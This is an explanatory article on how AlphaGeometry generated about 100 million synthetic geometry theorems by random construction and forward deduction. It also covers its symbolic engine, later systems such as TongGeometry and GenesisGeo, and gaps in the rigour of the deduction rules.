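# How AlphaGeometry made its own geometry theorems by forward deduction

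## What problem were machine-made theorems meant to solve?

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems of plane geometry. Google DeepMind published it in January 2024 and tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Part of the program is a neural network, which needs examples to learn from, but hardly any human geometry proofs existed in a form that a machine could use. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how they had a program generate about 100 million theorems, each with a proof, and trained the network on those alone.

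An olympiad has six problems, and typically two of them are geometry, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGeometry. A geometry problem gives facts about a figure, called premises, and asks for a proof of a further fact, called the conclusion. In Problem 1 of 2004, a fairly short example, ABC is an acute triangle in which AB and AC have different lengths. The circle with diameter BC cuts AB at M and AC at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The contestant must prove that the circle through B, M and R and the circle through C, N and R share a point on the side BC. Measuring a careful drawing earns no credit, because the proof must cover every triangle that fits the description.

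### Auxiliary points

Many geometry proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Geometers call this an auxiliary point, and they call adding it an auxiliary construction. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One can prove this by adding D, the midpoint of BC, and drawing AD. Triangles ABD and ACD are congruent because AB = AC by assumption, BD = CD since D is the midpoint, and both triangles contain AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

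Whether a proof needs an auxiliary point depends on the rules the prover starts with. *Newclid* (2024), a replacement for the rule-based part of AlphaGeometry, has a built-in rule called "Isosceles triangle equal angles", which solves the problem in one step without D. The triangle is only an illustration, because harder problems can't be solved with one stored rule. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of 2015, one of the problems it solved that human contestants found hardest, adds three points and takes 109 logical steps.

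Choosing such points is much harder for a program than deducing facts about the points it already has. Matsuda and VanLehn (2004) explain why in *GRAMY*, a paper on a geometry prover meant for a tutoring system. The existing figure contains finitely many segments, angles and triangles, and only finitely many relations could hold among them. A program that only applies rules to this figure must therefore eventually run out of new statements to deduce. (The argument assumes rules that do no arithmetic, since sums could keep producing new quantities.) If the program has not proved the conclusion by then, the figure itself has to change.

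Changes to the figure have no such limit. One can join two points, take a midpoint, drop a perpendicular or draw a circle, and each new point can be used in the next construction. Matsuda and VanLehn tried a brute-force program that deduces everything it can, tries every available construction, and starts again. They allowed it five constructions: copying a distance onto a line, dropping a perpendicular, raising one, drawing a parallel and marking a midpoint. On one of their problems, an average of 78 constructions were possible at each state of the search. At that rate, there are about 475,000 possible sequences of three constructions, the number used in the 2015 solution, each requiring its own round of deduction.

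Before 2024, programs handled this with rules of thumb written by people. Herbert Gelernter's prover of 1959, one of the earliest programs in automated reasoning, drew new lines only between points already in the figure. This limited the choices, but new points could arise only where such a line crossed another, so the prover could not add the midpoint D in the example above. Several later programs added points only to make one particular theorem applicable. Nevins's prover of 1975 did this for a theorem about right-angled triangles, and Coelho and Pereira's of 1986 for one about quadrilaterals. GRAMY generalised the idea by looking for any rule whose consequence matched the goal, then adding the segments the rule still lacked. It solved every problem of the kind it was designed for in a sample of school textbooks, and 86% of those from earlier studies. But these problems excluded ratios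 and sums of angles, which olympiad proofs use all the time.

Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues went furthest with hand-written heuristics. Trinh and colleagues count 18 of them, alongside 75 rules of deduction. One heuristic says that if OA and OB are perpendicular and equal in length, the program should extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. Matsuda and VanLehn object that Chou's construction rules add points without regard to the goal, so many of the points don't help the proof. Trinh and colleagues object instead that such a list is limited to the human experience that people have managed to hard-code as rules.

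Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, avoids auxiliary points almost entirely by replacing the figure with coordinates and the theorem with polynomial equations. It can in principle decide any geometric statement that takes the form of an equality, but processing the polynomials can take a great deal of time and memory, and the result is not a proof that a person can read. Trinh and colleagues wanted readable, step-by-step proofs and a method that might carry over to other parts of mathematics, so they still had to find auxiliary points.

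### Too few proofs to learn from

An alternative to hand-written heuristics was to learn from examples. Researchers had already done this in other fields of mathematics with language models, neural networks that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. After training on human proofs, such a model could supply the missing expression in an argument and leave the routine steps to a conventional solver. But someone first had to translate the proofs into a formal language, one strict enough for a computer to check.

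Almost nobody had written geometry proofs in a form a computer could check. Lean, a widely used general-purpose proof language, has a large library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. It serves algebra and number theory well, but it treats geometry algebraically and gives little support for the reasoning from diagrams used throughout olympiad solutions. *LeanGeo* (2025), a project to build a library for competition geometry, still described geometric results in Lean as scarce.

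The translation is difficult because the text of a geometry problem leaves many details to the diagram. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, give the example "D lies on BC". This may mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, on the segment including its ends, or strictly between them, and the text often doesn't state that B and C are different points. A human reader resolves these ambiguities by looking at the diagram. In Lean, the three readings are different theorems, and the software may accept each of them as well formed. The same difference appears in the 2004 problem above, where the contest asked for a common point on the *side* BC, while AlphaGeometry's version asks only for a point on the *line* BC.

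Shen and colleagues' system translated 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean, but 14 of the translations were false as written, and Lean confirmed counterexamples to them. After experts corrected those 14, the system proved them all. With a problem from the 2026 olympiad, this made 44 IMO geometry problems with Lean-checked proofs, so the shortage that shaped AlphaGeometry is much less severe now than when Trinh and colleagues designed it.

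Specialised geometry languages were easier to write in, but they contained only geometric relations, so they could not express the tools that human solutions often borrow from elsewhere, such as complex numbers. Translating the existing human solutions into Lean would have taken a great deal of work, and some of them could not have been fully translated into a geometry language. Trinh and colleagues chose a geometry language anyway and did without the human solutions.

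### The language and the prover

AlphaGeometry uses a language adapted from earlier geometry programs, which expresses facts through nine predicates, or fixed kinds of statement. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the program's successor, lists them as follows.

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cong a b c d` | AB and CD have the same length |
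| `perp a b c d` | AB is perpendicular to CD |
| `para a b c d` | AB is parallel to CD |
| `coll a b c` | A, B and C lie on one line |
| `cyclic a b c d` | A, B, C and D lie on one circle |
| `eqangle a b c d e f g h` | AB and CD form the same directed angle as EF and GH do |
| `eqratio a b c d e f g h` | the ratio of AB to CD equals the ratio of EF to GH |
| `aconst a b c d x` | the angle between AB and CD is x, from 0 up to but not including 180 degrees |
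| `rconst a b c d y` | the ratio AB : CD is the constant y |

A directed angle is always measured in the same turning direction, so a proof doesn't have to split into cases depending on how the figure is drawn. In this language, the premises of the isosceles problem are `triangle a b c; a b = a c`, followed by a question mark and the conclusion, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. None of the nine predicates expresses an inequality. In the 2024 system, people still had to translate each problem into this language by hand.

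AlphaGeometry works on the translated problem with two components. The first is a symbolic engine, a rule-based program that adds every fact that follows from the known ones and repeats this until nothing new appears. The complete set of facts it can reach is called the deduction closure of the premises. The engine is called DDAR because it combines a deductive database (DD), which applies geometric rules, with algebraic reasoning (AR), which handles equations between angles, ratios and distances. It usually finishes in a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

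The second component is a language model. Like the models behind chatbots, it takes a string of symbols and computes which symbol is likely to come next. But its training text contained only geometry in the formal language, and each example gave a theorem's premises, then its conclusion, then its proof.

In a proof search, the two components take turns. The engine runs first, and the search ends if the conclusion is in the deduction closure. If it is not, the model receives the problem and outputs one construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine then runs again on the larger figure, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 rounds. At each round, the program keeps up to 512 of the most promising sequences of constructions and drops the others, a technique called beam search. The engine carries out all the deduction, so a poor suggestion from the model wastes computing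 time without putting a faulty step into the proof.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on a set of 30 problems called IMO-AG-30 (IMO-30 in some later papers). They started from the olympiads held since 2000, with 2022 as the last year according to Google DeepMind, and left out combinatorial geometry, where the difficulty lies in counting or arranging objects. Their language could express 75% of the remaining geometry problems, and these became the set. A program scores one for a proof and zero for anything less. To compare programs with people, the researchers rescaled contestants' marks, so that 4 points out of 7 count as 0.57 of a problem. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30. Because the set includes only problems the language could express, this score is not a success rate for olympiad geometry as a whole.

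The model could suggest useful points only if its training examples contained some. To get such examples, the generator worked in the opposite direction from a human solver, starting with the points and finding theorems that needed them. It sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing a figure, and the symbolic engine derived every fact it could from each set (the deduction closure). The generator then traced each fact back through its derivation to the premises behind it. If those premises included points that weren't needed to state the fact, the generator moved those points from the theorem's statement into its proof, as auxiliary constructions. It then pruned the proofs by removing auxiliary points and rerunning the engine to see whether the conclusion still followed, keeping only the necessary points. This produced roughly 500 million examples, which deduplication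 reduced to 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. About 9 million of these had at least one auxiliary construction. Trinh and colleagues trained the language model on all 100 million, then trained it further on the 9 million.

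## How were the random premises chosen?

A generated theorem is useful only if some figure satisfies all its premises, and freely chosen premises often contradict each other. Suppose a program randomly chose three premises about a triangle ABC and got AB = AC, AB perpendicular to AC, and an angle of 60 degrees between AB and BC. The first two mean that the angle at B is 45 degrees, so no triangle satisfies all three.

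The more statements a program picks, the more likely they are to contradict each other. Four points in the plane have eight coordinates. Two of these numbers set the figure's position, one its orientation and one its size, and none of AlphaGeometry's nine predicates depends on those. That leaves four numbers for the shape, and each equation between lengths or angles usually fixes one of them. Five unrelated equations about four points will therefore usually have no solution, or only a useless one in which several points coincide. For n points, the limit is usually 2n − 4 unrelated equations.

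Contradictory premises would spoil the training data. In the triangle above, the engine could derive that the same angle is both 45 and 60 degrees, and then derive further falsehoods, each with a proof that obeys the rules. AlphaGeometry also checks its proof steps numerically against a drawing, and no drawing can satisfy contradictory premises.

### One point at a time

Trinh and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling construction actions instead of statements. A construction action is a command that adds a point in a defined relation to earlier points, such as "midpoint of AB". The premises are the facts that are true of the new point because of how the program placed it. *Definitions*, the documentation for a later revision of AlphaGeometry's released code, describes more than 60 actions. Nearly all fit into the first seven rows below, and Trinh and colleagues describe the kind in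 the last row.

| Kind of action | Examples | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | triangle, right triangle, rectangle, pentagon | several points with random coordinates, and any relations the shape implies |
| Point on a line | on AB; on the parallel to BC through A; on the bisector of an angle | one statement, and the point can still slide along the line |
| Point on a circle | on the circle with centre O through A; on the circle with diameter AB | one statement, and the point can still slide around the circle |
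| Intersection | of two lines, of two circles, of a line and a circle | two statements |
| Point tied to a segment or line | midpoint, foot of a perpendicular, mirror image | usually two statements |
| Centre of a triangle | circumcentre, incentre, excentre, orthocentre | two or three statements |
| Ready-made group of points | square on AB, common tangents of two circles, centroid with the midpoints of the sides | several points and many statements |
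| Point defined by a number | X such that angle ABX has a given size | one statement containing the number |

When an action only restricts the new point to a line or circle, the program can pair it with another such action and put the point where the two lines or circles cross. Otherwise it picks a random position on the line or circle.

Building a figure this way keeps it consistent because the earlier points already have coordinates when a new one is added. The new point has two coordinates. In the original language, as Chervonyi and colleagues point out, each point is the intersection of at most two lines or circles, so it never has to meet more conditions than it has coordinates. An action also imposes no new conditions on the older points. The construction can still fail if the intersection doesn't exist, because two lines are parallel or a circle is too far away. The documentation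 therefore attaches requirements to the actions. For example, intersecting AB with CD requires that the two lines are not parallel. A program can test this on the coordinates before it adds anything.

Here is a figure of six points that such a sampler could draw. The commands and premises follow the format in *Definitions*, and the starting coordinates are one possible random choice.

| Action | Premises it adds | Position |
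|---|---|---|
| `triangle a b c` | none | A (5, 12), B (0, 0), C (14, 0) |
| `foot d b a c` | `coll d a c`, `perp d b a c` | D (8.96, 6.72) |
| `foot e c a b` | `coll e a b`, `perp e c a b` | E (2.07, 4.97) |
| `intersection_ll h b d c e` | `coll h b d`, `coll h c e` | H (5, 3.75) |

The first action makes an arbitrary triangle ABC. The second drops a perpendicular from B to the line AC and calls its foot D, so D lies on AC and DB is perpendicular to AC. The third does the same from C to AB and gives E. The last puts H where BD and CE cross. The six premises determine all six coordinates of D, E and H.

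A and H both have 5 as their first coordinate, so H lies directly below A. BC is horizontal, so AH is perpendicular to BC. This fact is not among the premises, and the symbolic engine still has to derive it from them. Trinh and colleagues illustrate their generator with a figure that leads to the same conclusion.

Some good problems can't be built point by point. Chervonyi and colleagues give the example of a triangle ABC with incentre I (the point where the three angle bisectors meet) in which IA = 2IB. The bisectors already determine I, so the extra condition restricts the triangle itself, and no simple sequence of actions produces it. For such olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry2 starts from rough positions and adjusts all the coordinates together until every condition holds. It found figures for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour, restarting from new positions whenever an attempt failed.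 If the generator had chosen statements freely, it would have needed a search like this for every sample, and the search would always have failed when the statements contradicted each other.

### A billion draws and no human problems

At each step, Trinh and colleagues chose at random from the eligible actions, giving each the same chance. They used 100,000 processors, each with a different starting value for its random numbers so that they wouldn't all draw the same figures. Generating and processing the nearly one billion sets of premises took 72 hours, or about 26 seconds of processor time per set, including the deduction and the pruning of proofs.

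None of these figures came from a problem written by a person. Trinh and colleagues state that they used no premises from any human-designed problem set, and Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same day as the paper, describes the process as starting from a billion random diagrams. The olympiad questions were used only for testing. In a *Fortune* article that day, *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems*, Kahn (2024) wrongly reported that the team had taken olympiad questions and generated 100 million similar but not identical examples. If the training data had consisted of such variations, AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions out of 30 would be much weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

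Drawing actions uniformly also doesn't draw figures or theorems uniformly, because their proportions depend on how people wrote the list of actions. In *Definitions*, `circle` and `circumcenter` are two names for one action, which places the centre of the circle through three points. If the sampler used the list as it stands, the circumcentre was twice as likely to be drawn as the orthocentre (the point where a triangle's three altitudes meet). Tangents have a similar advantage, because the action that draws a tangent to a circle is a special case of the one that draws a perpendicular.

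### Human knowledge in the list of actions

Along with elementary ruler-and-compass steps, the list includes many larger constructions. One action places a triangle's incentre, and another places an excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side of the triangle from outside and the extensions of the other two. The centroid action adds the midpoints of all three sides and the point where the lines joining them to the opposite corners meet. Geometers named these points because so many theorems involve them.

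Such composite actions make famous configurations far more common. An incentre is the intersection of two angle bisectors, so a sampler without a special action for it could still construct one by drawing two bisectors of the right angles. But with 60 equally likely actions, a particular action comes up once in 60 draws, and a particular pair in a given order only once in 3,600. The action `ninepoints` adds the midpoints of the three sides and the centre of the circle through them. If the sampler then draws the feet of the altitudes, as it did twice in the example above, it has most of what it needs for the well-known theorem that the same circle also passes through those feet.

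Trinh and colleagues report that their generator rediscovered some fairly complex theorems and lemmas from the geometry literature. They attribute this to composite actions such as "taking centroid" and "taking excentre", which by chance produced figures containing the premises of those theorems. The rediscoveries are therefore weaker evidence of what random exploration can find than they first appear, because people had already given the generator single actions that construct important points.

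Some actions also supply theorems as premises. In the six-point figure, the engine had to deduce that AH is perpendicular to BC. The action `orthocenter h a b c` would have placed the same point H and supplied all three perpendicular relations as premises. These premises are consistent only because the three altitudes of a triangle always meet at one point. Likewise, `incenter` supplies three pairs of equal angles although two would determine the point, and `iso_triangle` supplies both the equal sides and the equal angles, which are linked by the isosceles theorem in the previous section. The generator can still find such theorems when it builds the figure in smaller steps, but not when they are already premises.

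The test problems influenced the vocabulary too. Trinh and colleagues knew of a more general language for building diagrams but chose a simpler one that was sufficient to describe the problems in IMO-AG-30. Two of the actions in *Definitions*, `e5128` and `3peq`, exist only to state particular problems in another of AlphaGeometry's test sets, which has 231 problems. It is unclear whether the sampler ever drew these two actions. If it did, the resulting training figures would share a configuration with a test problem, but not necessarily its conclusion or proof.

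People chose the actions that were randomly combined into premises, so the data was not made entirely "from scratch". This is still consistent with the claim that AlphaGeometry learned without human demonstrations, because a list of actions includes no worked solutions.

### A sampler with more structure

Later systems kept the construction actions but changed how they sampled them. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover whose generator uses a language adapted from AlphaGeometry's but sorts the actions into three groups. The first contains basic figures such as a segment, triangle or rectangle. The second contains actions that introduce a line or circle, and the third contains the rest, including feet of perpendiculars, incentres and excentres.

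Each sample begins with one basic figure. The program then repeatedly adds to it, either by randomly choosing two actions from the second group and placing a point where their lines or circles cross, or by randomly choosing one action from the third group. At the end, it may add points that depend on objects already in the figure, such as midpoints, reflections and more intersections. Before every step, it checks that the points the action needs already exist and that coordinates satisfying the action can be found, so a bad step fails before the program builds anything on it.

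Pairing the actions may help because a point at an intersection has two relations to the rest of the figure, rather than the one that a point free to slide along a line has, so the engine has more facts to reason from. Zhu and colleagues say they add the final intersections to increase the dependencies within the figure. They produced a million problems that need auxiliary constructions in 28 hours with 50 processor threads, a tiny fraction of the computing time behind AlphaGeometry's 9 million. But their engine is also about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, and they sped up the pruning about fivefold, so the reduction in computing time isn't all due to the sampler.

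### Should human problems guide the sampling?

GenesisGeo's sampler is more orderly than AlphaGeometry's, but it doesn't use existing problems to decide what to draw. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) argued for doing so. Their system, TongGeometry, treats the possible figures as a tree that starts from a blank canvas. Each branch adds a construction, so a path through the tree is a partly built figure. The researchers collected 196 olympiad problems and used statistics from them to guide the search towards the kind of figure that appears in competitions. The program also stored promising half-built figures and returned to them later to build something more complex. Some of the stored figures were configurations that olympiad coaches already knew well.

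The search ran for 30 days on 10,368 processor cores, or about 7.5 million core-hours, close to the 7.2 million processor-hours that AlphaGeometry's generator used. It followed 143 million paths and produced 6.7 billion problems, all of which need an auxiliary construction. AlphaGeometry produced 9 million such problems. The total is large partly because the search found an average of roughly 95 conclusions for each of about 71 million distinct combinations of a figure and its auxiliary constructions. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the same total in the journal version of the paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

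Zhang and colleagues argue for guidance on the grounds that olympiad problems occupy a small and peculiar part of geometry. Competition juries want problems that are short to state, hard to solve and elegant, which often means symmetrical. A sampler that treats all actions alike does not favour such problems, and they think AlphaGeometry's generator left the olympiad part of geometry underexplored. TongGeometry's problems include 4.1 billion that are symmetrical. With the help of an IMO gold medallist and a student from the Chinese national team, the researchers picked ten problems and submitted them to two competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a Beijing contest that is a qualifier for the national team, and the organiser of a US olympiad shortlisted two more. AlphaGeometry could solve only three of the ten.

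Chervonyi and colleagues, by contrast, kept to random figures when they built AlphaGeometry2, and named TongGeometry as an example of the approach they had rejected. One reason was the risk of contamination, where test problems end up in the training data and inflate the score. The other was that random figures may lead to theorems outside established human knowledge, whereas a search modelled on past olympiad problems will tend to stay close to those problems.

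TongGeometry shows how the first worry can arise even when no problem is copied. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 225 olympiad problems that they selected from the same pool they had used to guide the search. (They put that pool at 196, so some problems must have been counted more than once.) They report that none of the test problems appears in the training data, which rules out memorised solutions, but those problems still influenced what kinds of figure the models trained on. TongGeometry solved 183 of the 225 and AlphaGeometry 102. Some of that gap may come from the test resembling TongGeometry's training data more than AlphaGeometry's.

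The engines account for another part of the gap. Without any language model, TongGeometry's engine solved 101 of these problems and AlphaGeometry's solved 74. The learned components then solved 82 more for TongGeometry and 28 more for AlphaGeometry. Better training data could explain that difference, but TongGeometry also used larger models that had already been trained on other text, and a second model to estimate how many steps a proof still needed.

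Guidance wasn't necessary for a perfect score on the 30 IMO problems. TongGeometry solved all of them, but so did AlphaGeometry2, whose training data was grown from random figures. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaGeometry fell short of the best contestants because of how it explored geometry. Guidance may still be useful, since AlphaGeometry2's other changes could explain its score: a faster engine, larger models, a new search method and random figures twice the size of the original ones. Measuring what guidance contributes would require training the same model on guided and on random figures, with the same engine and the same amount of computing, and testing it on problems that had no part in the guiding.

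## How does the engine derive every consequence, and are the results true?

In the six-point figure from the previous section, D and E are the feet of the perpendiculars from B to AC and from C to AB, and H is where BD and CE cross. The symbolic engine can derive from this that AH is perpendicular to BC. When it generates training data, it applies every rule wherever it fits and keeps all the results, without a target conclusion.

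### The deductive database

The first half of the engine, the deductive database (DD), contains rules of the form "if P₁, …, Pₖ, then Q". Each P and the Q is a predicate applied to points, such as "A, B and C lie on one line". Newclid's *Rules* documents the 43 rules of the original AlphaGeometry, along with later additions. Here are three of the 43, where ∠(u, v) means the directed angle from line u to line v.

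| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Inscribed angles | A, B, P and Q lie on a circle | ∠(PA, PB) = ∠(QA, QB) |
| Converse of inscribed angles | ∠(PA, PB) = ∠(QA, QB), and A, B, P and Q are not on one line | A, B, P and Q lie on a circle |
| Midpoints of two sides | E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC | EF is parallel to BC |

The letters in a rule are placeholders. The engine looks for points in the figure that turn every "if" statement into a fact it already has, and then adds the "then" statement to its facts. It repeats this until no rule produces anything new. In the six-point figure, the first two rules lead most of the way to the fact about AH and BC:

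1. ∠(DA, DH) and ∠(EA, EH) are both 90 degrees, so A, H, D and E lie on a circle.
2. ∠(DB, DC) and ∠(EB, EC) are both 90 degrees, so B, C, D and E lie on a circle.
3. On the first circle, ∠(AD, AH) = ∠(ED, EH).
4. On the second circle, ∠(BD, BC) = ∠(ED, EC).

E, H and C are on one line, so the right-hand sides of steps 3 and 4 are the same angle. The turn from AD to AH therefore equals the turn from BD to BC. Since AD is perpendicular to BD, AH must be perpendicular to BC. The engine produces these steps along with everything else the rules allow.

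A program that stored facts as text would waste much of its effort on different ways of writing the same fact. Four points on a circle can be listed in 24 orders, and there are eight ways to write that AB and CD have the same length. Transitivity adds more statements. If six points lie on one circle, there are 15 ways to choose four of them and 24 orders for each choice, which makes 360 different `cyclic` statements.

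Trinh and colleagues avoided this by storing the facts in a graph. Equal lengths, for example, connect to the same node, so the program doesn't need a rule to conclude that a = c from a = b and b = c. The graph handles points on a common line or circle in a similar way. This makes some of the rules in Chou's older deductive database unnecessary during the search, and the program spells them out only when it prints a finished proof. Crisostomo (2025), in *A Look into AlphaGeometry*, says that the older program had about 70 rules and that the graph reduced the number to 43. According to *Newclid*, AlphaGeometry also makes some inferences outside these 43 rules, through functions in its code that the rule file doesn't list.

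### Algebraic reasoning

The second half of the engine, algebraic reasoning (AR), turns geometric facts into linear equations. For angles, each line has one variable, which is its direction measured from the horizontal. Directions that differ by π, or 180 degrees, count as equal, because turning a line by 180 degrees doesn't change its direction. If s(AB) is the direction of AB, an angle is the difference between two directions, and the equation ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes

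s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ).

Ratios take the same form through logarithms, because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference. AB : CD = EF : GH becomes

log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

Logarithms don't help with sums of lengths, such as AB + BC = AC, so for these AR uses variables that each give the position of one point along one line. A length is then the difference between two positions. AR also has columns for the constants π and 1, which let it express a right angle or a ratio such as 5 : 12.

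The last step of the proof about AH now takes one subtraction. Steps 3 and 4 become

s(AH) − s(AC) = s(CE) − s(DE)

s(BC) − s(BD) = s(CE) − s(DE).

Subtracting the second from the first gives s(AH) − s(BC) = s(AC) − s(BD). The right-hand side is a right angle by one of the premises, so the left-hand side is too. AlphaGeometry's original list also has a DD rule for this step. Newclid omits that rule and six others because AR already covers them.

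In general, AR rewrites each equality as a − b − c + d = 0 and enters the coefficients 1, −1, −1 and 1 as a row in a table with one column per variable. It then applies Gaussian elimination, which adds multiples of equations to each other until a few free variables determine the rest. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with three equalities between five variables. Some variables occur twice in the same equality, so the table contains a 2 and two entries of −2.

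| Equality | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b = b − c | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d − c = a − d | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b − c = c − e | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first two rows cancels a and c and leaves −2b + 2d = 0, so b = d. Substituting d for b in the third row gives c = 0.5d + 0.5e, and the first row then gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e. Every quantity is now a combination of d and e. AR compares these combinations and reports every pair of equal variables or equal differences. Here the new fact is b = d. On a number line, b is halfway between a and c by the first equality, and so is d by the second.

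But this conclusion can be false for directions of lines. Suppose a, b, c, d and e are lines at 0, 30, 60, 120 and 90 degrees. All three equalities hold if 180 degrees counts as zero. In the second, for instance, d − c is 60 degrees and a − d is −120 degrees, which is the same direction. Yet b and d are perpendicular. Two crossing lines have two bisectors at right angles to each other, and "halfway between" doesn't specify which one. The error comes from dividing 2b = 2d by 2. Mirek Olšák, who wrote an earlier geometry program on which AR builds and later co-wrote the AlphaGeometry2 paper, noted in the Lean community's Zulip chat in January 2024 that one may not divide in angle calculations modulo π as ordinary Gaussian elimination does. As another safeguard, AlphaGeometry checks each proof step numerically on a drawing, where perpendicular lines are easy to distinguish from parallel ones.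 The correctness of steps like this one therefore depends partly on the numerical check.

### Why the engine stops

DD and AR take turns. If DD finds that AB is parallel to CD, AR gets a new row with 1 in the column for s(AB) and −1 in the column for s(CD). AR runs the elimination again and returns any new equalities to DD, which may then apply more rules. Suppose the six-point figure also had a point F where AH meets BC. Once AR established the right angle at F, DD could find four more circles through F, and each would give AR more equal angles.

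Matsuda and VanLehn argued that deduction on a fixed figure must run out of new statements, and their argument also holds here, even though AR does arithmetic. With six points, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to fill the eight places of `eqangle`, and most of those are repeats or trivial. No other predicate without a number has more. Two predicates contain a number, but a given pair of lines has only one angle and a given pair of segments only one ratio, so consistent premises can't yield endless values. AR could form infinitely many sums from its equations, but it only outputs equalities that fit the fixed forms. No rule deletes a fact, so the order in which the engine applies the rules doesn't change the deduction closure.

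The closure doesn't contain every true fact about the figure. If O is the centre of the circle through A, B and C, and D lies on the same circle, then OD = OA. Newclid's developers found that the solver did not derive this and added a rule for it. AR handles only linear equations, so AlphaGeometry couldn't use Pythagoras's theorem, which squares the lengths. Newclid and Zhu and colleagues' GenesisGeo both added the theorem. Even AlphaGeometry2's engine has no rules for several techniques that olympiad contestants use, including inversion (a transformation that can turn circles into lines). Without added points, the 2024 engine's closure contains the conclusions of only 14 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30.

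### A faster search

Finding points that fit a rule takes a lot of computing. In the worst case, the work the original engine does to find similar triangles grows with the eighth power of the number of points, so doubling the points can multiply that work by 256. This mattered for AlphaGeometry2, whose random figures were up to twice as large as AlphaGeometry's.

Chervonyi and colleagues largely replaced this search with lookups. Their engine goes through all triples of points and records each triangle's shape in a hash table, a data structure that finds matching entries without comparing every pair. If a shape appears twice, the two triangles are similar. To find circles, the engine goes through every segment AB and every other point X, and records A and B with the angle AXB. In the six-point figure, the entry "A, H, 90 degrees" appears at both D and E, which gives the first circle in the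 proof above.

AR supplies the angle or length in each entry as a normal form, its unique expression in the free variables left by the elimination, rather than as a measurement from a drawing. Two entries match only if the known facts imply that they are equal. In the example with five quantities, b and d have the same normal form because AR has proved them equal.

Chervonyi and colleagues also dropped the explicit rules about angles and distances, which AR makes redundant, and rewrote the Gaussian elimination in C++, a faster programming language. They timed the old and new engines on 25 IMO problems that neither can solve without extra points. An engine can't stop early on such problems, because it never reaches the conclusion, so it has to compute the entire closure. The average time over 50 runs on a 64-core machine fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4, a factor of about 340. If these are totals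 for the 25 problems, the old engine took about 47 seconds per problem. This fits the results of Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They found that the original engine averaged 43 seconds on the 30 problems of IMO-AG-30, while their own took 1.75 seconds.

GenesisGeo's engine gets part of its speed from the drawing. Zhu and colleagues first compute the directions of all the segments numerically and discard every combination whose angles don't match. The engine must still use its rules to prove the remaining combinations, so the drawing can reduce the work spent on false equalities without adding any facts.

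The AlphaGeometry2 engine was much faster than the original but could deduce only slightly more, because Chervonyi and colleagues tried to keep its deductive power roughly the same. The main exception was a change in how it treats points.

### Two names for one point

The original engine couldn't accept two points with different names and the same coordinates, which ruled out a common method of proof. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle ω. X is defined only by two lines, so the rules about circles don't apply to it yet. A geometer may instead start from a point X′ where line a meets ω and prove that X′ lies on b. X′ is on the circle by construction, so the inscribed-angle rule applies immediately.

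Once the engine has proved that X′ lies on b, both X and X′ lie on a and b. Two different lines share at most one point, so X and X′ are the same, and X lies on ω. AlphaGeometry2's language model has to suggest X′, and the engine has to work with both names until it has proved that they refer to one point.

Chervonyi and colleagues therefore added a predicate, `overlap`, for two names that refer to the same point. Once the engine proves an overlap, it can use any fact about one name for the other. It can also prove an overlap by showing that both points are the centre of the same circle. The engines of Duan and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues support coinciding points too. The original generator derived all its training proofs with the original engine, so none of them could use this method.

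### Conditions that the rules need

Reasoning from true premises guarantees a true result only if each rule is correct, and many geometric theorems have exceptions. By the converse of the inscribed-angle rule, A, B, P and Q lie on one circle if ∠(PA, PB) = ∠(QA, QB) and the points are not all on one line. The second condition is needed because both angles are zero when all four points lie on a line, but no circle passes through them.

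Some rules also depend on orientation, which is whether the corners of a triangle run clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose ABC is an equilateral triangle and CB is extended beyond B to a point R with BR = BC. Triangles ABC and ABR share AB, and BC = BR. Because C, B and R lie on one line, the directed angle from AB to BC is the same as the one from AB to BR. By the side-angle-side test, the triangles would then be congruent, but the angle at B is 60 degrees in the first and 120 degrees in the second. Directed angles can't distinguish these two cases, but the triangles have opposite orientations, so checking orientation prevents the mistake.

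AlphaGeometry's original rule file left out some of the conditions its rules need. Newclid's documentation records that the orientation checks for similar triangles ran in the background and did not appear in the rules. Three other rules had no condition against points falling on one line. Under one of them, if AB is parallel to CD, O, A and C are on one line, and O, B and D are on another, then OA : OC = OB : OD. If O, A, B, C and D are at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a single line, the rule's stated premises hold because AB and CD have the same direction, but OA : OC is 1 : 3 and OB : OD is 1 : 2. Newclid's developers changed nine of the 43 rules and replaced five others for rigour. It is unclear whether the missing conditions ever led AlphaGeometry to derive a false statement, because its code may have screened out such cases.

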